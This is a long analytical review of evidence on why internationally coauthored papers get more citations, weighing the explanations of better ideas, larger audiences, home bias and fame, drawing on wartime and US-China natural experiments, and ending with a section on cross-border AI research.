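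Another difficulty is tacit knowledge, which people have trouble putting into words, such as a sense of which odd result is worth following up. Researchers in the same laboratory pick it up by watching and imitating each other, but email mostly carries what someone can write down. A distant partner can therefore send data or run an agreed analysis fairly easily, but may contribute less when the team is deciding what to study. Wagner and colleagues recommend paying for frequent face-to-face meetings, and sometimes choosing an alternative to international collaboration when the research is highly exploratory.

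They did not measure communication, so this explanation remains a hypothesis. One of their checks counts against the part about language. Papers whose authors' countries had no language in common were very slightly more novel than other papers, by about 0.5% of a standard deviation, although a language barrier should have made them less novel. The papers date from 2001 to 2005, before video calls and shared online documents were routine, so the difficulty of communicating may have changed since.

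Wagner and colleagues argue that scientists benefit from working side by side. They cite research in which scientists who had moved between countries had citation rates about 40% higher than those who had not. But a larger audience could explain the difference just as well, because moving gives a scientist colleagues in two places. So could selection, because the most successful scientists get the most offers to move.

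The difficulty of working at a distance might explain why international papers are no more novel, but it can't explain why they receive more citations. Wagner and colleagues attribute the extra citations partly to the audience effect. They expected that effect to fade quickly, but international papers stay ahead for a long time, so they add reputation as a second explanation. In their account, researchers seek out partners who are better known than themselves, and readers then cite the joint papers because of the famous name.

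The study did not record who cited the papers, so this part of the argument works by elimination. The reasoning is that less novel work should attract fewer citations, so something else must make up the difference. That premise is doubtful, because Wagner and colleagues themselves describe research in which highly novel papers appeared in lower-impact journals and took longer to gain recognition. Solid, conventional papers could therefore have more citations in the short run without help from the authors' contacts. Fame is also different from the audience effect, because a well-known scientist may attract readers to a paper whether or not it has a foreign coauthor.

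### A path through the audience

Mejia and colleagues cite a direct comparison of the two explanations in *The link between ethnic diversity and scientific impact* (2021). In that paper, Ding, Shen and colleagues found the path through audience diversity "substantially stronger" than the path through novelty. They studied ethnic diversity rather than international coauthorship, using 171,167 coauthored papers published from 2008 to 2012 in nanoscience, ecology, and information and library science.

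Ding and colleagues inferred each author's ethnic group from their name, using a program with 39 categories. Their diversity score is one divided by the average similarity between two authors drawn at random from the paper. A team from one ethnic group scores 1, and a team split evenly between two completely dissimilar groups scores 2. If the program often confuses the two groups' names and rates the groups as half similar, the evenly split team scores 1.33. This adjustment reduces how much misclassified names inflate the diversity score.

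The measure of audience diversity applies the same formula to everyone who wrote a paper that cited the original within three or six years.

Their novelty measure was stricter than Wagner and colleagues'. A pair of journals counted only if no paper since 1980 had cited the two together, both journals were in the more highly cited half, and other papers cited them together within the next three years. Pairs from distant specialties counted for more. Many papers had no such pair and scored zero.

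Mediation analysis then divides the link between team diversity and citations into several paths. Some run through a mediator, here novelty or audience diversity, and whatever remains is called the direct effect. The strength of a path is the product of its links. A link of 0.3 means that a rise of one standard deviation in the first variable goes with a rise of 0.3 standard deviations in the second. For nanoscience papers and three years of citations, the results were:

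| Path from team diversity to citations | Calculation | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Through novelty | 0.018 × 0.004 | 0.00007 |
| Through audience diversity | 0.299 × 0.287 | 0.086 |
| Direct | – | −0.030 |
| Total | | 0.056 |

In nanoscience, the path through the audience was more than a thousand times as strong as the one through novelty. If both were measured well, this would nearly prove that the extra citations in that field come from a larger audience. The pattern was similar in the other two fields. The direct effect was negative or absent once the model included the spread and size of the authors' countries. Ding and colleagues suggest that cultural barriers may make diverse teams harder to run.

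The total effect was small in every field. It was largest in information and library science, where moving from a uniform team to one split evenly between two dissimilar groups was associated with an increase in citations over six years equal to 0.285 times the field average.

The timing of citations also favoured the audience explanation. Team diversity was more closely related to citations over three years than over six. Audience diversity mattered more over three years, and novelty mattered more over six. This is hard to reconcile with the lasting advantage that puzzled Wagner and colleagues, although they studied papers from several countries, and six years is not very long to follow a paper's citations.

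### A mediator made out of citations

Mediation analysis gives a causal answer only under strong assumptions. The mediator must come before the outcome, and no unmeasured factor may affect any two of the three variables. Audience diversity does not meet the first requirement, because Ding and colleagues calculated it from the citations it is supposed to explain.

Additional citations tend to raise a paper's audience diversity score even when its potential audience stays the same. Suppose that a paper's readers come equally from ten unrelated ethnic groups, and that its citing authors are drawn at random from those readers. The score would be 1 with one citing author, about 1.8 with two, about 5.3 with ten, and about 9.2 with a hundred.

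The audience diversity score depends partly on the number of citing papers, so a diverse team that wrote a better paper would appear to have gained its citations through audience diversity. Ding and colleagues acknowledge this dependence but consider it too small to matter. It could also make the estimated direct effect of team diversity negative. If diverse teams tend to have diverse audiences regardless of how often they are cited, they need fewer citations than uniform teams to reach the same audience score. Comparing teams with equal scores would then make the diverse teams look less cited.

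One result survives this objection. If team diversity and audience diversity were connected only through the number of citations, the association between them would be about 0.02, because team diversity is only weakly related to citations. The actual association was 0.299, so more diverse teams did have more diverse audiences.

This still doesn't prove that contacts brought the readers. Mixed teams may work on topics that interest researchers of many origins. Self-citations left in the data also produce the same pattern, because a Chinese-named and a German-named author who cite their own paper make its audience more diverse. The study also measured how diverse the audience was, but not whether its makeup matched the team's. If contacts brought the readers, that pair should have more Chinese-named and German-named readers, but Brazilian and Korean readers would raise the diversity score just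 as much.

Ding and colleagues also did not control for the number of authors, because they believed their diversity score already accounted for most of it. The score does so only in part, since larger teams can still reach higher scores. The model omits two other confounders, the authors' earlier success and their funding.

The novelty path has the opposite problem. When most papers score zero, the measure can't distinguish a fairly original paper from a routine one, which weakens the estimated links from coauthorship to novelty and from novelty to citations. The comparison is therefore between a poorly measured mediator and one that is partly the outcome itself. It probably ranks the two paths correctly for this narrow kind of novelty, but it greatly exaggerates the difference between them.

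### Citations from the authors' own countries

Studies that record where citations come from avoid some of these problems, and they show that researchers everywhere favour work from their own country. In *Paper tiger?*, Qiu, Steinwender and Azoulay (2025) examined 3.75 million articles published in leading journals between 2000 and 2021, and the 202 million citations those articles received.

A large country will receive many citations from home even if nobody prefers local work. Qiu and colleagues therefore defined home bias as the share of a country's citations that come from home, minus its share of the world's publications. If researchers paid no attention to nationality, the two shares would be equal.

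| Country | Citations from home | Expected without bias | Home bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 57.2% | 14.9% | 42.3 points |
| India | 26.8% | 3.6% | 23.2 points |
| Iran | 24.8% | 1.6% | 23.2 points |
| United States | 37.1% | 21.2% | 15.9 points |

All of the countries compared had some home bias. Countries also cited each other more when they were closer together.

Home bias alone could produce a citation premium for international papers. In an invented example, two countries each have 100 researchers working on a topic. Each researcher has a 10% chance of citing a paper from home and a 4% chance of citing an equally good one from the other country. A domestic paper will get 10 + 4 = 14 citations on average. If researchers in both countries treat an equally good joint paper as their own, it will average 20, or 43% more.

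Some home bias comes from local relevance rather than contacts. A paper about Chinese soils will interest researchers in China more than those in Canada. But Qiu and colleagues found that in countries with a strong home bias, citing papers from home were less likely than foreign ones to be on a related topic, the opposite of what local relevance should produce. They mention the wish to please colleagues, editors and referees as a possible reason, though their data can't establish it.

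A paper's most immediate home audience is its own authors, but self-citation probably doesn't explain much of the citation advantage of international papers. Self-citations should increase with the number of authors, wherever they work. In Wagner and colleagues' data, an additional country was associated with 4.2 more citations when the number of authors was held constant, while an additional author was associated with only 0.15 more. These figures may understate the role of self-citation, because the model assumes a linear relationship and papers by huge collaborations strongly influence the per-author estimate.

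### Chinese chemists and American readers

Differences in quality could still explain why foreigners overlook a country's papers. Qiu, Steinwender and Azoulay (2022), in *Who Stands on the Shoulders of Chinese (Scientific) Giants?*, studied 751 leading chemists outside the United States, 156 of them in China. They chose chemistry because Chinese research in the field is strong, so poor quality is a less plausible reason for ignoring it.

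In chemistry as a whole, articles led by researchers in China received an average of 0.94 citations from the United States, compared with 1.92 for articles from other foreign countries. To compare work of similar quality, Qiu and colleagues matched the leading chemists' papers using coarsened exact matching, which AlShebli and colleagues had applied to ethnic diversity. They matched 6,905 articles from China with 9,287 from elsewhere on journal, publication year, number of authors, and when the lead scientist earned a PhD.

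They also matched the articles on citations from outside the United States, since American citations were the outcome, and scaled down citations from each author's own country to correct for home bias. For each article, they then found later American papers on closely related topics and checked whether those papers cited it.

American researchers were still 28% less likely to cite the Chinese articles. A difference in quality is unlikely to explain this, since the articles were about equally well cited in the rest of the world. Distance doesn't explain it well either, because no other leading country in chemistry had a similar disadvantage.

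The discount was only half as large for Chinese scientists who had trained partly in the United States. The audience explanation predicts this, because those scientists have former colleagues and teachers there. Selection may contribute, since China's strongest students are especially likely to train abroad, but the matching on citations should remove part of that difference.

Chinese-named scientists who worked outside China did not face a similar discount. Readers here seem to have responded to where the authors worked and whom they knew rather than to the ethnicity their names suggested. This fits Mejia and colleagues' finding that international coauthorship was more strongly linked to citations than mixed author origins were.

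The study shows that equally good papers can receive quite different numbers of citations depending on their authors' connections, which must be true if the audience explanation is correct. It doesn't measure what happens when a chemist in China takes on an American coauthor.

### What reference lists miss

Supporters of the better-ideas explanation can reply that unusual references are a poor measure of good research. Wagner and colleagues acknowledge that a discovery is different from a new combination of knowledge. Astronomers who announce a new planet may cite the same journals as everyone else in their specialty. A measure based on pairs of different journals also misses a new idea that joins two papers from the same journal.

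Many international projects exist to pool equipment, data or samples. Wagner and colleagues give the examples of particle physics, which needs machines that no single country can afford, and virology, where researchers may have to work with local colleagues at the site of an outbreak. Suppose doctors in six countries test an established drug together. Their paper will have much the same references as a paper on a trial in one hospital, so its novelty score will be no higher. But it deserves more citations, because it has more patients and readers can be more confident that the result applies outside one country.

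The REF results are consistent with this reply. REF assessors judged significance and rigour as well as originality, so an international paper could earn a higher score without containing a new idea.

International teams may also choose newer questions. *Why Do Papers From International Collaborations Get More Citations?* (Velez-Estevez, García-Sánchez and colleagues, 2022) mapped the themes of library and information science papers published from 2015 to 2019. International papers more often covered topics at the forefront of the field, such as artificial intelligence and social media, while domestic papers concentrated on established topics such as academic libraries. This finding comes from one small field and fits both explanations, because moving early to an important question is a good idea, but a fashionable topic also has a large audience. A domestic team could also have chosen the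 same topic.

Mejia and colleagues suggest that teams of diverse origins may also ask less mainstream questions. They base this on uncertain negative correlations between topics, but call the idea speculative because they did not measure novelty.

A larger audience can also be a benefit. If American chemists overlook good work from China, a coauthor who tells them about it saves them from repeating it and lets them build on it. A funder who wants useful results to spread would be right to pay for that. The money is wasted only if the additional readers cite the paper out of politeness or self-interest without using it.

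Researchers could help separate these possibilities by comparing international and domestic papers using only citations from countries where none of the authors work, much as Qiu and colleagues left out American citations when they measured quality. If the premium disappeared, home audiences would be its likely cause. If most of it remained, better research would be a more plausible explanation, though fame and contacts in other countries could still account for some of it.

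## What happened when outside events changed who worked together

Matching cannot adjust for talent, ambition or a well-equipped laboratory, because no database lists them. Natural experiments avoid part of this problem, because a war or government that cuts scientists off from foreign colleagues does so regardless of how good each scientist is.

Scientists with foreign ties still differ from those without them, so researchers usually compare changes instead of levels. Suppose that scientists with partners in the affected country averaged 50 citations a year before the event and 54 after it, while scientists with partners elsewhere went from 40 to 48. If both groups would otherwise have gained 8, the first group gained 4 fewer citations a year because of the event. Its original lead of 10 citations doesn't affect this estimate, whether the lead came from talent, money or reputation.

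This method, called difference-in-differences, depends on knowing how the affected group would have changed without the event. If both groups would have grown by the same percentage, the affected group should have reached 60 citations, and its loss is 6 citations instead of 4. The method also measures the combined effect of everything the event changed. For example, when a war separates scientists from their colleagues abroad, their students may also be drafted.

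### A war that divided science

Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018), in *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production*, studied the largest such break in scientific collaboration. The First World War split scientists into an Allied camp, including Britain, France and later the United States, and a Central camp of Germany, Austria-Hungary and their allies. After the war, Allied scientists boycotted those from the Central camp until 1926.

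Before the First World War, a German chemistry journal reached Harvard's library about 26 days after publication. In 1917 it took about 500 days. The time for *Nature*, which came from Britain, rose from 10 days to 27. Scientists held 443 large international congresses between 1900 and 1914, but only seven from 1915 to 1918. No German delegates attended the international mathematics congresses of 1920 and 1924.

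Iaria and colleagues first checked whether scientists had stopped using the enemy camp's research. They sorted each paper's references to work from the previous five years by whether it came from the scientists' own country (home), allied countries or the enemy camp. After 1914, the enemy share fell by 22 percentage points relative to the home share. They describe this as a decline of about 85%, but part of it was a rise in the home share. Because the three shares add up to 100%, their estimates imply that the enemy share itself fell by about 12 points, or roughly half.

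Two results suggest that scientists in the two camps cited less of each other's recent work because they did not know about it, rather than because they refused to cite it. They kept citing enemy papers from before the war, which they should also have stopped citing if they were refusing to cite the enemy. Papers from neutral countries also showed no similar drop in foreign citations.

### What the isolated scientists lost

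To measure the damage, Iaria and colleagues followed 8,734 scientists who held university posts by 1914. They compared fields that had relied on leading foreign research before the war with fields that had relied on leading research from home. Leading research here means papers that eventually ranked in the most cited 1% of their field. Two American fields show how much this reliance varied:

| Field in the United States | Leading research cited from the enemy camp | From allied countries | From home |
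|---|---|---|---|
| Biochemistry | 32% | 12% | 56% |
| Biology | 6% | 27% | 67% |

During the First World War, American biochemists lost access to much more of the research they had been reading than American biologists did. The estimates imply that after 1914, scientists in a field like American biochemistry published about a third fewer papers a year in leading journals than those in a field like American biology. For physicists in Italy, who had relied on research from the enemy camp more than almost anyone, the implied loss was 55% compared with a field that cited leading research only from its own country.

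Besides publishing fewer papers overall, scientists in the more dependent fields wrote fewer that led to a Nobel Prize nomination. They also introduced fewer new scientific words, such as "magnetron", and fewer new words that inventors later used in patents. Before the war, a scientist's chance of writing a paper that led to a nomination was about one in a thousand per year. The estimated fall was as large as that entire chance, but its exact size is uncertain because such papers were so rare and the estimate rests on 234 nominees.

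Iaria and colleagues did not use citation counts for any of these outcomes because the war had distorted citations. The audience effect is therefore a much less likely explanation here than in the coauthorship studies, since a scientist with fewer foreign readers might be cited less but would not write fewer papers as a result. Contacts could still have helped scientists get published, so Iaria and colleagues repeated the analysis using only journals from each scientist's own camp and found a loss almost as large.

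They also tested whether the war had hurt these scientists in other ways. Leaving out chemists, many of whom worked on weapons, made little difference to the results, and neither did adjusting for each country's war deaths. They found no sign in more than 6,500 obituaries that scientists who relied on foreign research had died in greater numbers. Before 1914 these scientists' output had been growing relative to that of other scientists, so it was not already in decline.

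The comparison with allied research is less conclusive. Scientists who had relied on leading work from allied countries lost about half as much, and that estimate was not statistically significant. Access to research would explain the smaller loss, because journals from allied countries still arrived. But the difference between the two losses could be due to chance when leading research is defined as the top 1%. The difference is clearer with broader definitions and the strictest set of controls.

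### Knowledge or coauthors

Iaria and colleagues classified scientists by the research their field cited, not by their coauthors, so an American biochemist could count as dependent on German journals without ever having worked with a German. International papers were still rare in 1981, so it is likely that few scientists had foreign coauthors in 1914. Most of the damage probably came from losing access to knowledge, although the study does not estimate the effect of lost coauthors separately. The study also does not address ethnic diversity, because the war changed which countries' scientists could communicate, not the mix of origins within a team.

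The scientists lost access to conferences, visits and letters as well as journals. Iaria and colleagues argue that personal contact helps people recognise which new work matters, and that recognising it is now the main difficulty because anyone can find millions of papers online. If they are right, a foreign colleague may still be valuable as a guide to freely available research. The wartime figures cannot show how valuable this guidance is, because they combine the effect of losing it with the effect of receiving journals more than a year late.

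Scientists who had published more than their field's median before the war lost 5 to 15 times as many papers and other outputs as those below it. They had more output to lose, and the less productive half declined more relative to prewar averages. Most of the additional papers from a policy that restores contact would therefore come from scientists who were already productive, even if others gained more in proportion to their earlier work.

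### American investigations of ties to China

A century later, the United States discouraged scientific collaboration with China without cutting off access to journals. In 2018 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US government funder of medical research, began investigating scientists with ties to China. Three months later the Justice Department launched the China Initiative, whose stated purpose was to prevent economic espionage. Only a small share of its cases included espionage charges, and many involved researchers who had not disclosed Chinese posts or income while receiving federal grants. The department announced in early 2022 that it was ending the programme.

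*The Impact of U.S.-China Tensions on U.S. Science* (Jia, Roberts and colleagues, 2022) examined the American side, using the publication records of more than 113,000 scientists from 2015 to 2021. It compared scientists who had worked with colleagues in China to those who had worked with colleagues in other foreign countries. This is better than a comparison to scientists with no foreign partners, because both groups had already shown that they could work across borders.

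Jia and colleagues found that after the investigations began, the scientists with partners in China became less productive relative to the others. The decline was larger when the measure included citations, and ABC 17 News put the fall in citation impact at 10%. The decline in productivity was also larger in fields that had received more NIH money and had more joint work with China. The final version, *The impact of US-China tensions on US science* (2024), appeared in the journal PNAS.

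The pandemic makes these results harder to interpret. It began about a year and a half after the first investigations and disrupted medical research more than most other fields. China also kept its borders closed to most visitors for longer than many other countries, which could have hurt scientists with Chinese partners even without any investigations. *What Is the Impact of U.S.-China Tensions on U.S. Science?*, a summary from SCCEI, a Stanford centre that studies China's economy, reports that in the more affected fields, both countries published less in 2019 and 2020 relative to the rest of the world. The pandemic cannot explain a decline in 2019, but the result combines both years, so it is unclear how much of the decline came in 2019.

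### The scientists on the Chinese side

*Scientific Isolation?* (Aghion, Antonin and colleagues, 2025) compared two groups of researchers in China. The first group, of 23,662, had relied heavily on American coauthors from 2008 to 2012 and had no European ones. The second, of 17,858, had relied heavily on European coauthors and had no American ones. Pandemic travel restrictions separated both groups from their foreign coauthors, so the pandemic is less likely to distort this comparison than the one in the American study.

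Both groups were scientists working in China whose names indicated Chinese descent, so ethnic origin cannot explain a difference between them. The difference comes from the country where their partners worked, or from something else that changed around 2018 for scientists with American ties. Aghion and colleagues count the NIH investigations as part of the same event, so they cannot separate the effects of the two programmes.

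They estimated these average losses relative to the level before the event:

| Outcome for the scientists with American ties | Joint work with American coauthors | All work |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | −7% | −1% |
| Papers in leading journals | −14% | −9% |
| Citations | −14% | −6% |

Aghion and colleagues weighted each joint paper by its share of American authors and used papers with European coauthors as the comparison. The scientists' total number of papers fell slightly, and the drop was only weakly significant. Their papers appeared less often in leading journals and received about four fewer citations a year per scientist.

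They became less likely to publish with a new American coauthor, but their chance of publishing with any new coauthor did not change. The coauthors who replaced the Americans had lower h-indexes on average. The particular partner seems to have mattered here, since replacing an American with someone from another country would have made little difference if every foreign partner brought the same benefit. This fits the finding by Thelwall and colleagues that the advantage of international papers depends on where the partners work.

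Citations to the Chinese scientists' papers from the United States, China and other countries outside Europe fell, but those from Europe did not. This is a partial test of the audience effect, because losing only American readers should have reduced only American citations. Fewer of their papers also appeared in leading journals, more than half of which were European. The simplest explanation for most of this is that the papers were weaker, though the fame of the lost coauthors may also have mattered.

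### How reliable the Chinese estimates are

The two groups' trends before 2018 often differed, and became similar only after Aghion and colleagues adjusted for field, seniority, earlier output and other characteristics. The study therefore still relies partly on the kind of statistical adjustment that natural experiments are supposed to make less important. However, the unadjusted data show no earlier decline that could have continued after 2018, and the average change is about the same size with or without the adjustments. Aghion and colleagues also repeated the analysis as if the event had happened in 2010 and found no similar break.

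Aghion and colleagues report that Li and Wang used a similar design and also found a negative effect, but a considerably smaller one.

Aghion and colleagues' figures for China as a whole are much less certain than those for the 23,662 scientists they studied. These scientists' losses amounted to only about 1% of China's papers in leading journals. Aghion and colleagues also estimate a national loss of about 20%, but this assumes that joint work was as important to every other Chinese scientist as it was to this group, which they chose for its reliance on Americans.

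Their paper is also inconsistent about American researchers. In the conclusion, they write that Americans with Chinese partners do not appear to have suffered, but in the discussion they cite the losses that Jia and colleagues found and describe them as similar in size to the Chinese losses. The study has no estimates of its own for American scientists' productivity, so Jia and colleagues' findings are the better guide.

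### Fear, lost funding or lost partners

Fear ended some collaborations. Aghion and colleagues cite a 2021 survey of researchers at leading American universities. Among those who had recently done research involving China, 16% had ended or suspended a collaboration early or unexpectedly. The most common reason, which 61% gave, was that they wanted to distance themselves from colleagues in China because of the China Initiative. SCCEI's summary of the interviews by Jia and colleagues describes a similar reluctance to start or continue joint work.

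Fear can also reduce output without ending any collaboration. ABC 17 News reported on a survey of 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities, many of whom had considered leaving the country or no longer applying for federal grants. Scientists who stop applying out of fear lose funding, so the effects of fear and lost funding may be hard to separate. The survey also shows how scientists' origin affects the American results. The investigations concerned ties to China, but they worried scientists of Chinese descent, some of whom may have worked less productively for that reason alone.

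The American losses were larger in fields with more NIH money. Funding could explain this, but the NIH was also the investigator, so scientists in those fields had more reason to be afraid and more grants to lose. We can infer from this pattern that the NIH mattered, but not how.

The Chinese results point more towards lost partners as the cause. Most of these scientists worked outside the reach of American investigators, though some had joint grants and visits to lose. Their losses also depended on the role their American coauthors had played. Chinese scientists who had relied mainly on American last authors, usually the senior researchers on a paper, published 23% fewer papers in leading journals. Those who had relied on Americans in the middle of the author list, who mostly play supporting roles, lost very little. This difference fits the loss of partners who ran projects better than it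 fits a general climate of suspicion, which should have hurt both groups.

The most successful scientists also lost the most citations. The third with the most citations before the event lost about 16 a year, or 13% of their earlier average, while the middle third lost about 3, or 6%. The losses tended to be larger in fields where American researchers dominated. Both patterns make sense if good partners were scarce, since a leading scientist in such a field has few equally strong people to work with instead.

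Aghion and colleagues tried to estimate how much research output was lost with each partner. If a Chinese scientist lost an American who would have done a quarter of the work on a four-author paper, and nobody replaced the American, the loss would be a quarter of a paper. In the data, the total loss of papers in leading journals was about four times the lost American share, as though each American had been essential to the whole paper.

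This ratio may overstate the importance of coauthors because it attributes the entire decline to lost coauthorship. Some of the decline could have come from cancelled visits, students who no longer went to the United States, or colleagues who had never been coauthors but stopped giving advice.

Aghion and colleagues describe a study by Flynn and others in which Chinese authors who had cited American work and those who had cited British work followed similar productivity trends after 2018. Reliance on American papers, which were still available online, apparently did not predict losses, but reliance on American coauthors did. In 1914, a field's reliance on foreign papers had predicted large losses. The two periods differ in many other ways, but the comparison suggests that the damage after 2018 came from losing access to people and resources rather than to published knowledge.

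### Breaking a partnership and starting one

Scientists lost 6% of their citations when their American ties weakened, but for several reasons, a funder who pays for new ties could see a gain of a different size.

Scientists mostly keep the partnerships that work, so an outside event that breaks up existing partnerships destroys unusually good matches. A new grant mostly adds partnerships that scientists had not considered worth the trouble. In an invented example, possible foreign partners would add anywhere from 0 to 10 citations to a project, with all values equally common, and working abroad takes effort that scientists value at 5 citations. Scientists choose only partners who add more than 5, and these add 7.5 on average. If a travel grant lowers the effort to the equivalent of 3 citations, the new partners will be those who add between 3 and 5, or 4 on average. A ban on collaboration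 would therefore lose 7.5 citations per partnership, almost twice the 4 that the grant would add.

The example assumes that scientists know how valuable a partner will be. Often they have never met the person who could help them most, or cannot afford to visit. A grant that introduces them could create better partnerships than the ones they already have. So whether new partnerships are more or less valuable than old ones depends on what had prevented them. Iaria and colleagues cite work by Catalini, Fons-Rosen and Gaulé showing that lower travel costs lead to more collaboration between scientists in different cities. Cost was evidently preventing some partnerships that scientists wanted. But scientists in different cities may be in the same country, and more collaboration does not necessarily mean better papers.

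Ending a collaboration also interrupts work in progress. Aghion and colleagues suggest that the investigations stopped some projects shortly before completion, which is one reason losses could appear within a year or two. A new partnership starts without a nearly finished paper. The partners first have to learn each other's methods and decide what to study, which may take time from their existing projects. Any fear the investigations caused also has no equivalent when a scientist receives a travel grant.

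Losing a good partner can hurt, whether or not the partner is foreign. Britta Glennon, who studies international collaboration at the Wharton School, told R&D World that a large body of research shows that losing a collaborator does lasting damage to scientists' productivity. The Chinese scientists in the comparison group kept their partners, so a funder choosing between a foreign and a domestic partner cannot tell from the study whether losing an American did more harm than losing an equally strong colleague in China would have.

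These events are also weak evidence about the effect of ethnic diversity. Scientists in China who replaced an American coauthor may have ended up with a more diverse team or a less diverse one, depending on the ethnic origins of the old and new coauthors. A direct test would vary the mix of origins while keeping countries and skills the same, for example by assigning people to teams at random. Random assignment would keep the results from being skewed by successful scientists attracting partners from everywhere, but it would also prevent scientists from choosing partners who suit the project.

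Restoring old ties may not reverse the damage, as the end of the wartime boycott shows. By 1927 German journals were reaching Harvard almost as quickly as before the war, and German scientists were again attending most international conferences. Yet by 1930 the scientists who had relied most on leading research from the enemy camp had not regained their prewar position relative to those who had relied on research from home.

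## Cross-border teams in AI research

The AI papers that Mejia and colleagues collected are largely about applications of AI. Two studies of AI research itself found different results for international coauthorship. Papers coauthored by American and Chinese researchers receive far more citations than similar papers from either country without the other. But in natural language processing, the branch of AI concerned with human language, international papers have almost no citation premium.

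### Joint papers by American and Chinese teams

*China and the U.S. produce more impactful AI research when collaborating together* (AlShebli, Memon and colleagues, 2024) examined 5.4 million AI papers from 2000 to 2021. Like the 2018 study of ethnic diversity, which two of the researchers had also worked on, it used Microsoft Academic Graph and coarsened exact matching.

The researchers assigned each paper to the country of its last author, who usually runs the laboratory. An American-led joint paper has its last author in the United States and at least one coauthor in China, and a Chinese-led one is the reverse. They then compared joint papers with other papers from the same year that had the same number of authors and a last author at the same institution. For example, they would compare a six-author paper led from Tsinghua University in Beijing, with one author at Stanford, to six-author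 Tsinghua-led papers from the same year that had no American coauthor.

The abstract claims that the two countries have always had more impact when working together, but the results are less uniform. Chinese-led papers with American coauthors had more citations in every period. American-led papers gained nothing from Chinese coauthors in the first decade, and a clear premium appeared only in the last five years. An earlier version of the analysis, which ended with papers from 2018, gave these differences in citations over two years:

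| Year | American-led papers with Chinese coauthors | Chinese-led papers with American coauthors |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | −18% (not significant) | +92% |
| 2008 | −15% (not significant) | +120% |
| 2011 | −3% (not significant) | +121% |
| 2014 | +18% (not significant) | +81% |
| 2016 | +58% | +52% |
| 2018 | +57% | +45% |

For 2015–2018 as a whole, the premium was 59% for American-led papers and about 55% for Chinese-led ones.

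The Chinese-led premium shrank while the average number of citations for Chinese papers without American coauthors rose from 2.0 for 2005 to 7.9 for 2018. It is harder to tell why the American-led premium grew. Chinese coauthors may have become better partners as Chinese AI research improved. But China also had far more AI researchers by 2018, so a Chinese coauthor could bring a paper many more readers than in 2005.

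AlShebli and colleagues also found that American-led papers had the most impact with Chinese coauthors, whereas Chinese-led papers had more impact with coauthors in India, South Korea, Australia, the UK or Canada than with American ones. They suggest that the United States might therefore lose more than China if the two stopped collaborating, but call this analysis exploratory.

### What the matching leaves out

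Matching by institution misses differences between laboratories. Tsinghua, for example, has many AI groups, and the ones with contacts at Stanford are probably among its strongest. The matching does not account for a group's funding, computing power or earlier citations. It also ignores where the other authors work, so the premium may partly come from having a coauthor at a famous university, whichever country it is in.

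Many of the AI scientists who collaborate between the United States and China have lived in both countries. Researchers who had moved from the United States to China had American coauthors on 54% of their later papers, compared with 3% for similar researchers in China who had not made that move. Researchers who had moved from China to the United States had Chinese coauthors on 42% of their later papers, compared with 1% for similar researchers in the United States who had not. In both countries, the movers had more experience, more publications and more impact than other AI scientists there. Joint papers therefore come disproportionately from scientists who were already successful.

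A name-based program also classified at least 96% of the movers in each direction as having Asian ancestry. Much of this collaboration may therefore be international without being ethnically diverse, so its premium is weak evidence of any effect of ethnic diversity.

To account for differences between laboratories, AlShebli and colleagues compared joint papers with other papers by the same last author. The premium persisted, especially in recent years. This comparison is better, but a professor may still choose foreign partners for her most promising projects. They also had to allow gaps of up to two years between the papers they compared, which matters in a field growing this fast. American-led papers without Chinese coauthors averaged 7.8 citations for 2016 and 10.4 for 2018, a rise of 33%. If a professor's joint papers tend to be her later ones, some of their citation lead comes from timing.

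Another check removed citations from the lead author's country, in case researchers were citing compatriots to raise their country's standing. The results were similar. But for an American-led paper, this check keeps the Chinese citations, which a Chinese coauthor's contacts would bring. In an invented example, an American-led paper gets 10 citations from the United States, 2 from China and 3 from elsewhere. Adding a Chinese coauthor raises the Chinese citations to 6 and changes nothing else. The joint paper then has 27% more citations when all are counted and 80% more when American ones are removed, even though the whole gain is an audience effect.

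Conference acceptances are better evidence that joint papers differ in more than their audience. AlShebli and colleagues found that joint papers appeared more often at five leading AI conferences, where reviewers do not see authors' names. However, they compared simple percentages here, without matching on team size or institution. They also included papers nobody would have submitted to these conferences, such as applied work meant for an engineering journal. If joint teams do less of that work, a higher share of their papers will appear at the conferences even if reviewers accept their submissions no more often.

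The premium also appeared within computer vision, pattern recognition and machine learning, so broad differences in topic do not explain it. The study reported novelty only for whole countries, so it does not show whether joint papers contained newer ideas.

### Language processing and library science

*Is Higher Team Gender Diversity Correlated with Better Scientific Impact?* (Zhang, Zeng and Zhao, 2026) controls for international coauthorship in two regressions using citations from Google Scholar. The other controls are the year, the topic, the number of institutions, whether any institution was highly ranked, and whether the team had at least six authors.

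| | Natural language processing | Library and information science |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Three leading conferences, 1979–2021 | 14 journals, 1990–2021 |
| Papers with several authors | 14,004 | 14,113 |
| International coefficient, two years | 0.0111 (not significant) | 0.0905 (significant) |
| Approximate premium, two years | 1% | 9% |
| Approximate premium, five years | 2% (not significant) | 11% (significant) |

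The two-year estimate for language processing has a 95% confidence interval from about −4% to +6%, so the data are hard to reconcile with a large average premium. The five-year estimate is also close to zero, so the short citation window does not explain the result.

The control for team size is crude because it treats teams of two and five authors alike, and a better one would probably have lowered the estimates further. Zhang and colleagues also acknowledge that they did not adjust for authors' publication records. In library science, the premium remained after they divided the papers into 22 topics. Velez-Estevez and colleagues found that international teams prefer newer topics, but this result suggests that the preference is unlikely to explain all of the premium.

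The result for language processing does not necessarily contradict the American and Chinese one. It covers only papers accepted at leading conferences, so it misses any help that foreign partners give a team in getting accepted. Controlling for the journal has the same limitation.

The regression also averages over all partner countries and more than 40 years. In 2005, Chinese-led AI papers received nearly twice as many citations when they had American coauthors, but American-led papers received no more citations when they had Chinese coauthors. An average dominated by American-led papers would have shown little of the Chinese teams' large gain.

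### How much AI research crosses borders

*Tracking developments in artificial intelligence research* reports that about 41% of American AI articles from 1991 to 2019 had international coauthors, compared with about 31% of Chinese ones. Chinese coauthors appeared on 14% of the American articles and British coauthors on 4%. *Has China caught up to the US in AI research?* (2023) similarly found that more than 70% of China's AI papers had no foreign coauthors and fewer than 12% had American coauthors.

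The rates also depend on the subject. *Research on artificial intelligence, machine and deep learning in medicine* reports that about 30% of medical AI articles had authors in at least two countries, and that this share had stayed the same over the years. The share was 75% for the UK, 45% for the United States and 26% for China. Researchers in a large country can find more of the partners they need at home, so a low rate does not mean they avoid foreign collaborators.

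Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields*, studied 106,622 papers from 13 leading conferences and found that collaboration patterns differed by subfield. International collaboration in machine learning was relatively concentrated, while language processing increasingly depended on large collaborations led by companies.

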